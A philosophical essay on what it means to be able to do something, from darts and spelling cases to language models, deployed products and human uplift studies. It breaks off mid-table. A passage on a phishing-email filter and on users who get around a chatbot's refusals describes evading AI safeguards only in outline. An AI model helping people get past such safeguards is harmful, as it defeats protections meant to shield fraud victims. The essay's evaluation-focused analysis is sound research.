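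The same idea explains the case of Kenny's darts novice. Whether she hits the board may depend on her, but which half she hits doesn't. Mandelkern and colleagues have to say that, on a particular occasion, either "she can hit the top half" or "she can hit the bottom half" is true, but nothing determines which.

Santorio also has a counterexample to their theory. Ben is a mediocre darts player, but a magician will guide his dart to the target as soon as he throws it. He would hit the target if he tried, so their theory implies that he is able to. Santorio thinks there is a clear sense in which he isn't, because hitting the target has nothing to do with what Ben is like. Mandelkern and colleagues considered requiring a non-accidental link between the person and the result, but were inclined to think that speakers who say "can" suggest such a link rather than assert it. They may be right, since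 "Ben is able to hit the target with the magician's help" sounds fine.

An earlier version of the theory, Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, required S to be in a state causally sufficient for the result. The later version also allows other kinds of dependence, because an algorithm may be able to approximate the solutions to an equation, which isn't a matter of cause and effect.

Whether someone counts as able to do something depends heavily on the background conditions. It normally sounds wrong to say that Ava is able to win a fair lottery, but it can sound true if only people whose names begin with A are allowed to win. Santorio explains this by adding to the background that someone will draw Ava's ticket, and by counting her name as one of her features. If the background can include that much, we need to know why it can't also include the right code when Maisy dials at random.

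The same problem arises with the red sweets. If we hold the woman's aversion fixed, there is no world in D where she takes a sweet, so she isn't able to take one. But for the darts player, the background included an intention to throw. If the woman's background includes an intention to take a sweet, D can contain only worlds where her aversion is weaker or gone, and she takes one in those. Santorio's theory gives the right answer only if we already know that the aversion should stay and the intention should not be added.

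The table applies the three theories to the same cases. Some of the entries are for cases that their authors don't discuss.

| Case | Mandelkern and colleagues | Lewis | Santorio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sweets, when the woman doesn't know about her aversion | able on the subjective reading, unable on the objective one | unable | unable, if the aversion stays fixed |
| Graceful dancer | able, by following the music | able, if her movements are basic actions | able, if the background includes music and not an effort to be graceful |
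| Safe with an unknown code | not clearly able on the subjective reading, able on the objective one | able, unless we also require knowledge | neither true nor false, if luck decides which number she dials |
| Putt missed because of a tremor | able only if another available stroke would have worked | able | able only if the background excludes tremors |
| Steel under pressure | able, if people could get it to withstand the pressure | not covered | able |

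Lewis's treatment of luck is the simplest, but it works less well for a beginner at darts who might hit the bullseye. Some movement of her arm would send the dart there. Whether she is able to make that movement depends on whether her lack of skill is an obstacle, and Lewis says we are ambivalent about this when she could acquire the skill.

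## Whether one lucky success shows ability

Anthony Kenny (1976) argued that succeeding at something once by luck doesn't make a person able to do it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in his life and never manage it again, because he lacks the ability. Kenny also used his own spelling as an example. He could never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and he got it right half the time. He thought that whenever he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly even though he couldn't spell it.

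Mandelkern (2024) points out in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that the two examples concern different kinds of ability. The darts player lacks the general ability to hit bullseyes, and everyone agrees that one hit doesn't give him that. The spelling example is about ability on a particular occasion. Philosophers disagree about such cases, such as whether someone who hits the bullseye at three o'clock by pure luck was able to hit it then.

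Schwarz's blog post *Ability, control, and chance* distinguishes two reasons why one lucky success doesn't show ability. The first is that people with an ability succeed reliably, whenever the need arises and in varied circumstances, which the lucky player can't do. The second is that they can guarantee success without relying on favourable conditions outside them, and the lucky player can't do that either.

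### Success in enough situations

Jaster bases a whole theory, the "success view", on the first of these ideas:

An agent is able to perform an action if and only if the agent performs it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to.

A situation here is a stretch of time in a possible world. The proportion is a fraction, which Jaster calls the modal success rate:

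success rate = (relevant situations where S intends to do A and does it) ÷ (relevant situations where S intends to do A)

A modal success rate differs from a track record, which counts only actual attempts and matters only as evidence of the modal rate. Someone who has thrown one dart in her life and hit the bullseye has a perfect track record, but her modal success rate may be very low.

The conversation determines which situations are relevant and how high the rate must be. A baseball batter who gets a hit three times out of ten is very good, but nobody would say that a driver who got home safely three times out of ten could drive. Quality can count too. Jaster suggests a simple model in which R measures how reliably someone performs, Q measures how well, and m and n are weights that depend on our interests:

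overall success rate = (m × R) + (n × Q)

For an archer, for example, n is normally zero.

The success view deals with both of the main problems for the conditional analysis. One missed putt hardly changes the golfer's success rate, so she keeps her ability. If we hold the patient's coma fixed, there are no relevant situations in which she intends to raise her arm. Her success rate then has a denominator of zero, so it is undefined, and the view correctly implies that she is unable to raise her arm. Like Davidson, Jaster refers to intending rather than trying. This also helps with the woman who doesn't know about her aversion to red sweets. She can decide to take one, but she nearly always fails to, so her success rate is low.

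On Jaster's view, the lucky darts player clearly lacks the general ability to hit the bullseye, but it is less clear whether she had the specific ability to hit it on that throw. If we hold every detail of the throw fixed, there is only one relevant situation, and she hits the bullseye in it. Jaster accepts that success in a single situation may be enough for a specific ability, though never for a general one.

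However, a high success rate doesn't guarantee control. Anyone who intends to roll below six with a fair die will succeed five times out of six. That is far more often than the batter succeeds, but it takes no skill, and the person rolling has no control over the result.

### Control on the occasion and availability in general

The die example comes from *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert 2022), which argues that "reliable" covers two different things. An agent has local control over a particular performance if she would still have succeeded had things been very slightly different. Global availability depends on how many circumstances leave the act open to her.

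Kikkert uses the example of a translator to argue for treating local control separately. Suppose that to exercise an ability, someone only had to succeed in most nearby situations. A translator with a 1 percent chance of a mistake in each sentence would then exercise her ability on every sentence she got right. But if the text has 100 sentences and the mistakes are independent, she will translate all of it correctly only about 37 percent of the time. A perfect translation of the whole text would be largely luck, even though she exercised her ability on every sentence. Timothy Williamson had noticed the same problem with knowledge, where many small risks of error can add up to a large one. Kikkert concludes that exercising an ability requires success in all of the very nearest situations, not just most of them.

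This gives four kinds of claim. The last example is an addition to Kikkert's.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing A is open to S | someone who rolls a six with a fair die |
| Doing A with local control is open to S | a learner driver who parks well on one occasion |
| Doing A is generally open to S | rolling a number lower than six |
| Doing A with local control is generally open to S | an experienced driver parking |

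The lucky darts player is able to hit the bullseye only in the first sense, which is close to Mele's simple ability. So Kikkert doesn't deny that success shows a kind of ability, but thinks we mean more than this when we say someone can read Urdu or play the saxophone.

Some philosophers think that success can come from ability without being robust. In an example that Kikkert adapts from Duncan Pritchard, Artemis shoots at a target and hits it. She doesn't know that Apollo has bewitched all the other targets so that a force field stops any arrow that comes near them. She could easily have aimed at one of those and failed, but her hit still seems to be due to her skill. Kikkert replies that the nearest situations are those at least as normal for the task as the actual one. On this view, Artemis exercised her ability to hit ordinary targets, and she would hit nearly any of those. She has no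 ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings, so she wasn't exercising that ability when she made her shot.

This seems right about Artemis, but the requirement is still very strict. If the golfer's wrist could easily have trembled, she didn't have local control even when the ball went in. The argument about the translator may not force us to accept this requirement. We could say instead that the translator is very good at translating single sentences and less good at translating long texts without a mistake, as her results suggest.

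### After the throw

The lucky player's ability is much harder to deny once the dart is in the board. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan imagines a terrible player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The player then argues that he must have been able to hit it, since he did, and it seems we have to agree. It would also have been very odd for him to say before the throw, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will", or even "but I might". This oddness is easy to explain if success always shows ability.

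But Boylan doesn't think success always shows ability. His counterexample is a player like Kenny's novice, who never misses the board but can't control which half he hits. He knows he will hit either the top or the bottom. If success were enough for ability, he could conclude that on this throw either he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. The problem gets worse if we divide the board into a million numbered regions. He is bound to hit one of them, so there would be a particular region that he can hit on this throw. That sounds like an incredible boast, but it would follow from his never missing the board.

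Boylan explains both sets of judgments by what is settled at the time. The idea goes back to Aristotle's example of a sea battle. Suppose a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight tomorrow. If someone says today that there will be a battle, many philosophers think this is neither true nor false yet. But if the battle takes place, we are happy to say afterwards that there was going to be one. Boylan's rule for "can" works in a similar way. "S can do A" is:

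- true if there is an available action such that, if S did it, S would do A however the unsettled facts turned out;
- false if, whichever available action S did, S would fail to do A however they turned out;
- indeterminate in other cases.

Before the lucky throw, the player might hit or miss, so "I can hit the bullseye" is indeterminate and he shouldn't assert it. After the throw, the outcome is settled, so "I was able to hit it" is true, even though his skill hasn't changed. On this account, past success shows past ability, but someone about to succeed by luck doesn't yet count as able to do it.

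### The chance of being able

Mandelkern, who developed the act conditional analysis with Boylan and Ginger Schultheis, goes further. He thinks anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, however lucky they were. His main evidence is how we judge probabilities.

Susie, a small child, insists that she can hit the bullseye. Suppose that she hits it about once in every thousand throws, and that she will throw a dart at three o'clock. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then is obviously 0.1 percent. But if ability required control, the chance would be zero, since we know that she has no control over where the dart goes.

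People who answer "0.1 percent" don't seem to be confusing the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye with the chance that she will. Mandelkern tests this by making it uncertain whether she will throw at all. If there is a 50 percent chance that she will throw, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05 percent, but the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye still seems to be 0.1 percent. In another example, Ginger makes 10 percent of her free throws and has a 20 percent chance of coming on to take one. The chance that she will score is only 2 percent, but a coach who asks how likely it is that Ginger can make the shot should be told "10 percent".

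In these cases, the chance that someone is able to do something equals the chance that she would do it if she tried. Mandelkern takes this as support for some kind of conditional analysis. The possibility rule does badly because Susie's hitting the bullseye is almost certainly compatible with the facts about her and her surroundings.

| Theory | Chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye |
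|---|---|
| Ability requires control | 0 |
| Possibility rule | about 100 percent |
| Conditional analysis | 0.1 percent |

We might instead say that "able" presupposes control. Mandelkern replies that asking how likely something is sounds wrong if we know that one of its presuppositions is false. For example, if we know Liam has never missed a rent payment, it makes no sense to ask how likely he is to miss another one. The question about Susie doesn't sound wrong in that way.

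Mandelkern says Kenny's examples seemed so convincing because we confuse what we shouldn't assert with what is false. Suppose Alice is about to draw a card from a face-down pack. There is a 50 percent chance that she can draw a red card and a 50 percent chance that she can draw a black one. She can draw one of the two colors, but we don't know which, so we shouldn't assert that she can draw red, or that she can draw black. In the same way, Kenny was able to spell "seize" on any occasion when he would have guessed right, even if we didn't know that and so shouldn't have asserted it.

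In an earlier draft of the paper, Mandelkern (2023) gives the same answer to Boylan's example of the two halves of the board, but he reports that some people who agree about Susie have no clear view about the cards or the two halves. He also suggests in the draft that general ability may involve control, because having something under control may just mean that someone generally succeeds if they try. Boylan's theory may be compatible with the judgments about Susie if a claim that is still indeterminate can have a probability between 0 and 1.

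Mandelkern doubts that "able" has two senses, only one of which requires control. If one sense did require control, there should be a reading on which it is true that there is no chance Susie will be able to hit the bullseye at three, even though she might hit it. He finds no such reading.

Mandelkern's evidence is his own intuitions and some informal polling, but the judgment about Susie is hard to reject. The spelling example supports him less well. A teacher who knew that Kenny was guessing would probably say that he can't spell "seize" but has an even chance of getting it right. Mandelkern could reply that she is thinking of Kenny's general ability, and he may be right, but that is also the ability she has reason to care about.

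### What counts as doing it

Schwarz thinks that both sides are right, because "can" has a weaker and a stronger reading. They differ in what counts as performing the act. He introduces the idea with Tallulah, whose left arm is paralysed. She could pick it up with her right hand, just as she could pick up a cup, so in one sense she can move it. But we would normally say that she can't, because moving it that way isn't what we have in mind. Schwarz suggests that we often exclude lucky performances in the same way:

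- S can do A *effectively* if and only if S does A in at least one accessible world.
- S can do A *transparently* if and only if, in at least one accessible world, S does A because of a decision that gives S good reason to believe that she will do A, provided that doing A is under her control.

Kenny can write the letters of "seize" in the right order, so he can spell it effectively. But he can't spell it transparently, because choosing those letters gives him no good reason to believe he will be right. The same distinction applies to the face-down cards. Kenny can transparently pick a card that is red or black, but he can't transparently pick a red one, and he can't transparently pick a black one. So Schwarz can keep the possibility rule and still accept what Kenny said about the cards.

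We seldom use the effective reading for darts, but Schwarz describes a case where it is natural. Betsy, a beginner, is recovering from an accident, and we are discussing which points on the wall she could reach with a dart. If the bullseye is low and close enough, we can truly say she can hit it.

The transparent reading matters for what people ought to do. If Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe but doesn't know the combination, telling her to open it would be pointless, and we wouldn't blame her for failing to. When we ask what she ought to do, we are interested only in acts she would know how to perform.

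Someone can have this kind of knowledge without being skilled. Schwarz imagines a time traveller telling Betsy that her next dart will hit the bullseye if she throws it. She can then hit the bullseye transparently, although she is as bad at darts as before. On Jaster's view she still lacks a general ability, because her success rate hasn't improved.

The two readings also don't explain the judgments about Susie. She can almost certainly hit the bullseye effectively and certainly can't hit it transparently, so neither reading makes the chance that she can hit it 0.1 percent. Schwarz seems to need a third reading, on which being able to hit the bullseye means she would hit it if she tried.

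Schwarz himself mentions another difficulty. If Maisy opens the safe by luck, it sounds very odd to say that she wasn't able to open it but did, though this should be fine as long as we mean "able" transparently. He suspects the oddity has to do with how "was able to" behaves in the past tense.

### "Was able to" and "can"

If someone says that Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night, we usually conclude that he lifted it. Linguists call this implication an actuality entailment. "Luc can lift the suitcase" has no such implication, because it can be true even if he never touches the suitcase.

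The past tense doesn't always work this way. *Causation and the logic of ability* (Nadathur 2022) quotes Thalberg's (1972) remark that "was able" sometimes means "had the ability" and sometimes means "did". In the paper's example, "In her twenties, Marja was able to swim across the lake" means only that she had the ability, while "This morning, Marja was able to swim across the lake" means that she swam across it.

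French marks the difference in the verb. The perfective form, "Luc a pu soulever la valise", presents the event as complete and implies that he lifted the suitcase. The imperfective form, "Luc pouvait soulever la valise", describes how things stood at the time, so a speaker can add that he was afraid of hurting his back and didn't lift it.

Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, noticed that the perfective form also presupposes that Luc tried. Speakers assume this even when they deny that he was able to lift the suitcase, or ask whether he was. If we combine the presupposition with the conditional analysis, the actuality entailment follows:

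1. "Luc was able to lift the suitcase" (perfective) presupposes that he tried to lift it.
2. By the conditional analysis, the sentence is true only if he would lift it if he tried.
3. He did try.
4. So he lifted it.

Boylan and Schultheis also explain why the sentence presupposes that Luc tried. They propose that a speaker can use the perfective only if events up to the end of the time in question settle whether the claim is true. If Luc tried, he either lifted the suitcase or failed to, and this settles whether he would lift it if he tried. If he didn't try, normally he might have succeeded or failed, so nothing settles it. A ten-tonne suitcase would be an exception, because everyone would know the result without an attempt.

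This explanation relies on the simple conditional analysis, but some of the usual objections don't apply here. The comatose patient and the woman with the red sweets are counterexamples because they can't try, and the perfective form is used of people who did try. The graceful dancer is a harder case. It seems fine to say that she was able to dance gracefully last night, meaning that she did, although she would have failed if she had tried to be graceful. A version of the analysis that let her try something else, such as following the music, might account for her case.

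Actuality entailments also weaken one of the arguments that success is enough for ability. If "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw" means little more than "I hit it", then it follows from "I hit it", but that isn't evidence about the ability someone has before throwing. This objection applies less to Mandelkern's evidence, which is mostly about throws that haven't happened yet.

### Proving a theorem

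The same distinction applies to reports about AI systems. "The model was able to prove the theorem" normally means the model proved it. To support this, we need a correct proof and good reason to think the model produced it, but we don't need a success rate. The report is still true if the model failed 999 times first, just as it's true that the lucky darts player hit the bullseye.

"The model wasn't able to prove the theorem" suggests that the model tried and failed, which is misleading if nobody asked it to try. Even if it did try, the failure wouldn't show that it can't prove the theorem, just as one missed putt doesn't show that a golfer can't putt.

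"The model can prove such theorems" is a claim about a general ability, so one proof isn't enough to make it true. The speaker has to say which theorems count as "such" theorems, what help and how much time the model gets, and how often it must succeed. The evidence should come from attempts at a varied sample of those theorems, which the testers choose before they know the results. In Jaster's terms, these results are a track record, and they support the claim only if the model would do about as well on the untested theorems. The required success rate depends on the use. Someone who can check every proof automatically may be happy with a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but someone who must rely on a single unchecked answer would not be.

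Schwarz's effective reading is too weak for this claim. A language model usually chooses each word or part of a word partly at random, and it may give almost every possible continuation at least a tiny chance. In that case, for any provable theorem with a short enough proof, there is an accessible world where the model writes out that proof. Schwarz makes a similar point about Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of pi but can say any ten digits, including the right ones. Being able to say them in this sense doesn't show that Cyril knows any mathematics.

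One proof can still be good evidence of a general ability, because luck explains some successes much better than others. Kenny had an even chance of spelling "seize" correctly, and Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, but a model writing at random would almost never produce a correct proof several pages long. Besides ability, the main remaining explanation is that the model had seen the proof before and reproduced it. Testing it on related theorems whose proofs it can't have seen would help to rule this out. Smith similarly distinguished Blanking John from Ignorant John by asking how each would answer slightly different questions.

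## Whose ability it is: the model, the deployed system or its user

In the claim "The model can prove such theorems", "the model" could mean a trained network, the chatbot a company has built around it, or several copies working together. We can't test the claim properly until we know which. On one definition of ability, only agents have abilities, so the claim is false of any of the three that isn't an agent.

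### Do abilities require an agent?

Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, only agents have abilities, so a machine has them only if it is an agent and some of what it does counts as action. According to the entry, philosophers disagree about what actions and agents are, and both notions are probably vague. The entry sets aside borderline cases, which may well include language models.

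In everyday speech, people ascribe abilities much more freely. Kittle collects examples in which certain enzymes are not able to digest fibrous proteins, a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and the United Nations may or may not be able to adapt to political change. A reviewer suggested that some of these sentences don't contain the agentive "can". Kittle replied that Mandelkern and colleagues, whose theory Kittle was criticizing, wanted it to cover subjects that aren't obviously agents. That is a fair reply to them, but it doesn't answer someone who reserves the word "ability" for agents. Thomas Reid, writing in 1788, thought that even "the wind blows" misapplies an active verb.

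Some philosophers of machine learning ask what makes "this model is able to do A" true, and leave open whether the model is an agent. This seems sensible, because much of the disagreement over agency is about how to use the word "agent". If a chatbot correctly answers a wide range of multiplication questions, that is evidence that it can multiply, whether or not it is an agent.

But agency does matter to some theories of ability. Jaster's success rate counts only situations in which the subject intends to act, so a system without intentions would count as unable to do anything, as would the comatose patient. Testers could instead count the situations in which someone asks the system to act, but that would be a different theory. Maier's options are acts open to an agent, so a system that isn't an agent would have none. If a system is an agent, its failure may also mean that it decided not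 to give the right answer, and we can ask whether it is to blame.

### Whether language models are agents

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a common view that agency is the capacity for intentional action, meaning action caused by mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Whether a language model has such states is disputed.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) starts from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining what something does by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett thought that anything we can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system by definition. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. He argues that we have good reason to view many AI systems as agents in this sense.

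In List's view, free will also requires alternatives to choose from and control over the resulting action. A system has control if its goals or beliefs make the difference to what it does, meaning that it wouldn't have acted as it did without them and would act the same way in similar circumstances with them. List doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets all these conditions.

A language model may contradict itself when different people ask it the same thing, so perhaps nothing inside it is stable enough to be a belief. In reply to this objection, List uses Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that something like beliefs could arise as a by-product of training, because training rewards a model for predicting text and an accurate picture of the world helps with that. Experiments are needed to find out whether such beliefs have arisen.

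The case is stronger for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on written goals, plans and memories. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that such programs can have both. An exception is the theory that mental states must play the roles psychologists find in human minds, because these programs' internal workings differ so much from ours.

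Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models aren't the kind of agents that can be morally responsible. A model may give a different answer each time because it picks words partly at random, but this randomness isn't choice. List could agree, since he doesn't look for agency in unpredictability either. Keshet also argues that models don't commit themselves to what they write, and that reasons don't guide their outputs. These are reasons not to blame a model, but being able to write a working program requires much less than being morally responsible.

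In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge language models by a standard from theories that tie the mind to a living body. They argue that a language model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and isn't fully the source of its interactions with the world. They conclude that it is a "library-that-talks" and not an autonomous agent. Yet they write that language models can explain jokes and learn from a single example. So even people who deny that models are agents find it natural to say what models can do.

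*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency we ascribe to them. But agency may be a matter of degree. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) rates systems on five scales: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. On this account, giving a network tools can make it more of an agent without changing the network itself. But tools don't remove the network's weaknesses. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* points out that such systems still make things up, and that people can still talk them out of their safety rules.

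### From the network to the product

List says that if an AI system has free will, that free will belongs to the system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it. A phone wouldn't acquire free will just by running an app. But "the system as a whole" could mean several things.

At the centre is the trained network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, or weights, were set by training. Given some text, it assigns a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It doesn't write anything by itself. A sampling method turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. If z is a token's score, the usual rule is:

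probability of a token = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose someone asks a network for 17 times 24, and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next: "408", with a score of 2, and "398", with a score of 1. The chance of the right answer is then about 73 percent at a temperature of 1, 62 percent at a temperature of 2, and 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5. If the sampling method always picks the token with the highest score, the chance is 100 percent. The network is the same in all four cases, so the success rate depends on the sampling method as well as the network.

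Further training does change the network. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text well but can't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers. If we identify a network by its weights, the resulting chatbot contains a different network from the base model, even if both have the same name.

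A company that deploys a model usually adds hidden instructions, tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests or replies. It may also run many copies of the model as a team. People ascribe abilities to groups as well as individuals, and Kittle's examples include groups such as the United Nations. A team of copies may be able to finish a proof that no single copy could, just as an orchestra can play a symphony that none of its members can play alone.

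| Subject of the claim | What it includes | Something it might be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | the weights and how they are connected | give the right answer the highest score |
| Network with a sampling method and prompt | also a way of picking tokens, and some instructions | answer correctly 88 percent of the time |
| Product | also hidden instructions, tools and filters | look up today's exchange rate |
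| Team of agents | several copies, and a way of sharing the work | finish a proof too long for one copy |
| Person using any of these | also the person's skill, knowledge and aims | file a correct tax return with help |

An ability may belong to something narrower than the product. Suppose a user tells a chatbot the combination of Maisy's safe. The chatbot can repeat the number later in that conversation, but not in a new one unless the product stores memories. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the term "virtual instance" for the model as it runs in a single conversation. A virtual instance needn't be tied to one machine. Computers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive steps of the same conversation, and one chip may handle several conversations at once.

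Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these things, if any, has a mind. They report that David Chalmers objects to choosing the model itself because it is an abstract object, never changes during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different settings. These objections matter less for ability. A network that doesn't change between tests is convenient to measure, and the tests can include the different settings. So the best candidate for what a user is talking to may not be the best candidate for what has an ability.

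### Whatever stays fixed

Under one proposed rule, a feature counts as part of the model if testers hold it fixed across all their tests, and as a background condition, like the lighting when someone inspects vases, if they vary it. Researchers often vary the prompt, the sampling method and even the way they divide text into tokens, so the philosophers who propose this rule identify a language model with the trained network. They regard this as largely a convention, to be judged by how useful it is.

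Suppose people testing a bank's online assistant can change only the customer's question, while the hidden instructions, sampling method and filter stay the same. By this rule, their results are about the product. Researchers who download the underlying network and vary everything around it get results about the network. If both groups report what "the model" can do, they may seem to disagree even though they tested different things.

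The rule is less helpful when testers keep something fixed by accident. If every test so far has been in English, the rule seems to make English part of the model until someone runs a test in Finnish, even though the network stays the same. Outside testers may not know what is fixed, because companies often don't disclose what they have added. The rule helps readers work out what a set of results is about, but testers still have to choose what to vary based on what they want to know, as with the program's random seed.

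### A text the network can write and the product cannot

Suppose a network, when asked for a phishing email (a message designed to trick people into revealing their passwords), writes a convincing one 95 times out of 100. A company builds a chatbot around this network and adds a filter that withholds every phishing email and, unlike real filters, never makes a mistake.

The network can still write the email, because it produces the text each time and the filter only stops the text from reaching the user. But if writing the email means giving it to the user, the product can't do it. In Vihvelin's terms, the network keeps its narrow ability, which depends only on its internal properties, but has lost the wide ability because of its surroundings. The product lacks even the narrow ability, because the filter is inside it.

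*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as ever, but anyone who tests it in the box is measuring the glass and the box together. We can say that the filter masks an ability of the network, but not of the product, which never had it.

Voudouris and colleagues don't think there is one correct thing to test. They recommend that every evaluation test the system people use, and add that safety evaluations may need to examine the base model more thoroughly. A determined user may get past a deployed system's safeguards, so it is useful to know both what the base model can do without them and how much they prevent.

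What users can do is a further question:

- A beginner who asks the chatbot for a phishing email gets nothing. If she knows no other way to use it, she can't produce one with its help.
- Another beginner asks for several harmless pieces of text and combines them into a phishing email herself. She can produce one with the product's help, although the product can't write one.
- An experienced fraudster can write the email with or without the chatbot, so its help makes no difference to whether he can.
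- Someone with her own copy of the network can run it without the filter. She is using the network, not the product, so the product's limits don't apply to her.

So users may be able to do something with a product's help even if the product can't do it alone. But a capable product doesn't guarantee that its users can do what they want with it. Someone with a model that writes perfect phishing emails may still be unable to steal a password because she doesn't know how to send the emails without getting caught.

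### Measuring people along with the system

Researchers study this kind of ability in human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task, often a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer network. A simple measure is:

uplift = success rate with the system − success rate without it

Voudouris and colleagues object that the outcome of such a study depends on the people even more than on the AI system. Sorting participants by their skill in computer security isn't enough, because team size, personality, motivation and knowledge of how to get around a chatbot's refusals also affect the result. This makes it unclear whether the study measures something about the AI system or the ability of the human team.

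Suppose 5 percent of beginners succeed at a task without help. With a chatbot, 10 percent succeed if they give up when it refuses, but 45 percent succeed if they know how to get around its refusals. Experts go from 80 percent without the chatbot to 85 percent with it. The uplift is 5 percentage points for beginners who give up, 40 for beginners who get around the refusals and 5 for experts, although they all used the same product.

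Assigning people at random to work with or without the system would answer part of the objection. If the two groups are large enough, they should be similar in skill and motivation, so better results in the group with the system would be good evidence that it helped. But the same system might help other people much more or much less, so uplift depends on the users as well as the system.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank AI systems using studies of different groups, but less so for a government that wants to know whether beginners can break into a network with a certain chatbot's help. The government's question is partly about people, so their skills and motives belong in the measurement, but it is hard to specify which people. Kittle notes that we also ascribe abilities to idealised subjects, as in "the average person is able to recall approximately 5,000 faces". Similarly,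 "a beginner can do this with the chatbot" may be true of a patient beginner with a free month but false of one who gives up after an hour.

It may also be hard to separate what the person contributes from what the system does. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models can help to form a person's intentions as well as carry them out. A participant in an uplift study might choose a method of attack only because the chatbot suggested it. By comparing her group with people who worked alone, researchers could find that the chatbot raised the success rate, but they would also need to look at the conversations to find out whether it supplied the plan or helped with one she already had.

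## The conditional analysis applied to language models

Even if "the model" means the trained network, we still need to know what makes it true that the network can, for example, add two numbers. Harding and Sharadin (2024), who proposed the rule that whatever testers hold fixed belongs to the model, answer with a version of the conditional analysis in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They then have to explain what trying could be for something that may have no intentions.

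### Kevin and his vases

The main example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, we have to decide which vases to show him and what counts as success. If we show him Yuan dynasty vases instead, we can learn about his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. With a language model, testers also have to turn each question into a prompt. To test whether it can add 23 and 34, they could use "What is 23 + 34?" or many other prompts.

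Harding and Sharadin think an account of capability must meet three demands, one of which is reliability. Kevin might judge a single vase correctly by luck, so he has to succeed with a range of vases. They make the same point about models with UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. If "57" is one of its 50,000 possible tokens, UNIFORM will begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right answer once in 50,000 times, but it has hardly any interesting abilities. How reliable a model must be depends on the task. With hate speech, we may worry if the model produces it in any situation.

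An account of ability must also distinguish competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when the light is poor or something distracts him. Similarly, a model may score much better when testers change the prompt or the sampling method, even though the network hasn't changed.

These two demands suggest a definition that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most people who work on machine learning:

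A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does the task.

This adds a requirement of reliability to the possibility rule. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability differently, requiring a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts to stay well above a baseline and hold up under small changes in wording. A model that needs one special prompt could meet the first definition but not the second.

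### Right for the wrong reason

Finally, a model should get no credit for coincidence. Kevin might classify every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he is sorting the vases by wear and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the worn ones. In either case he is reliable on these vases but can't detect forgeries in general. An auctioneer who handled only vases that Kevin had memorised could still sensibly employ him.

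Real models have succeeded in similar ways. McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT, an early language model, could tell if one sentence follows from another. BERT did well on the standard tests, largely by following rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion whose words all appear in the premise. This rule works for "The judge and the lawyer arrived, so the lawyer arrived", but not for "The judge thanked the lawyer, so the lawyer thanked the judge". When they wrote examples for which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

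*DataTrace* (2026) shows that the problem persists in AI agents that try to trace faults in data to their causes. Depending on the model, 15 to 23 percent of the correct answers had no proper basis in the evidence, and this share was not consistently lower for the more accurate models.

But memorisation doesn't explain everything that models do. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello games without telling it the rules. They then retrained it with a quarter of the possible lines of play missing and tested it on ordinary games. 99.98 percent of its moves were legal, which it could hardly have achieved by looking up games it had seen.

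The practitioners' definition doesn't exclude coincidence. It allows any prompt, so a model that could only copy numbers would count as able to add if testers put the right answer in every prompt.

### A test for trying

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional:

A model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which, across questions, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task.

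They call this "trying" for convenience, and nothing depends on whether it deserves the name. An output can be directed at a task and still be wrong. A good explanation also predicts what would have happened if things had been different, which suggests a test. An output is directed at a task if and only if:

- it changes when testers change the input in ways that are relevant to the task; and
- it stays the same when they change the input in ways that are irrelevant.

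Harding and Sharadin apply the test to three prompts that can all lead to the answer 57. One is "What is 23 + 34?" The other two put an instruction before the question, either to output 57 whatever the user asks or to output a random number between 50 and 60. The table shows the results we would expect.

| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
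| Question only | 58 | 57 | yes |
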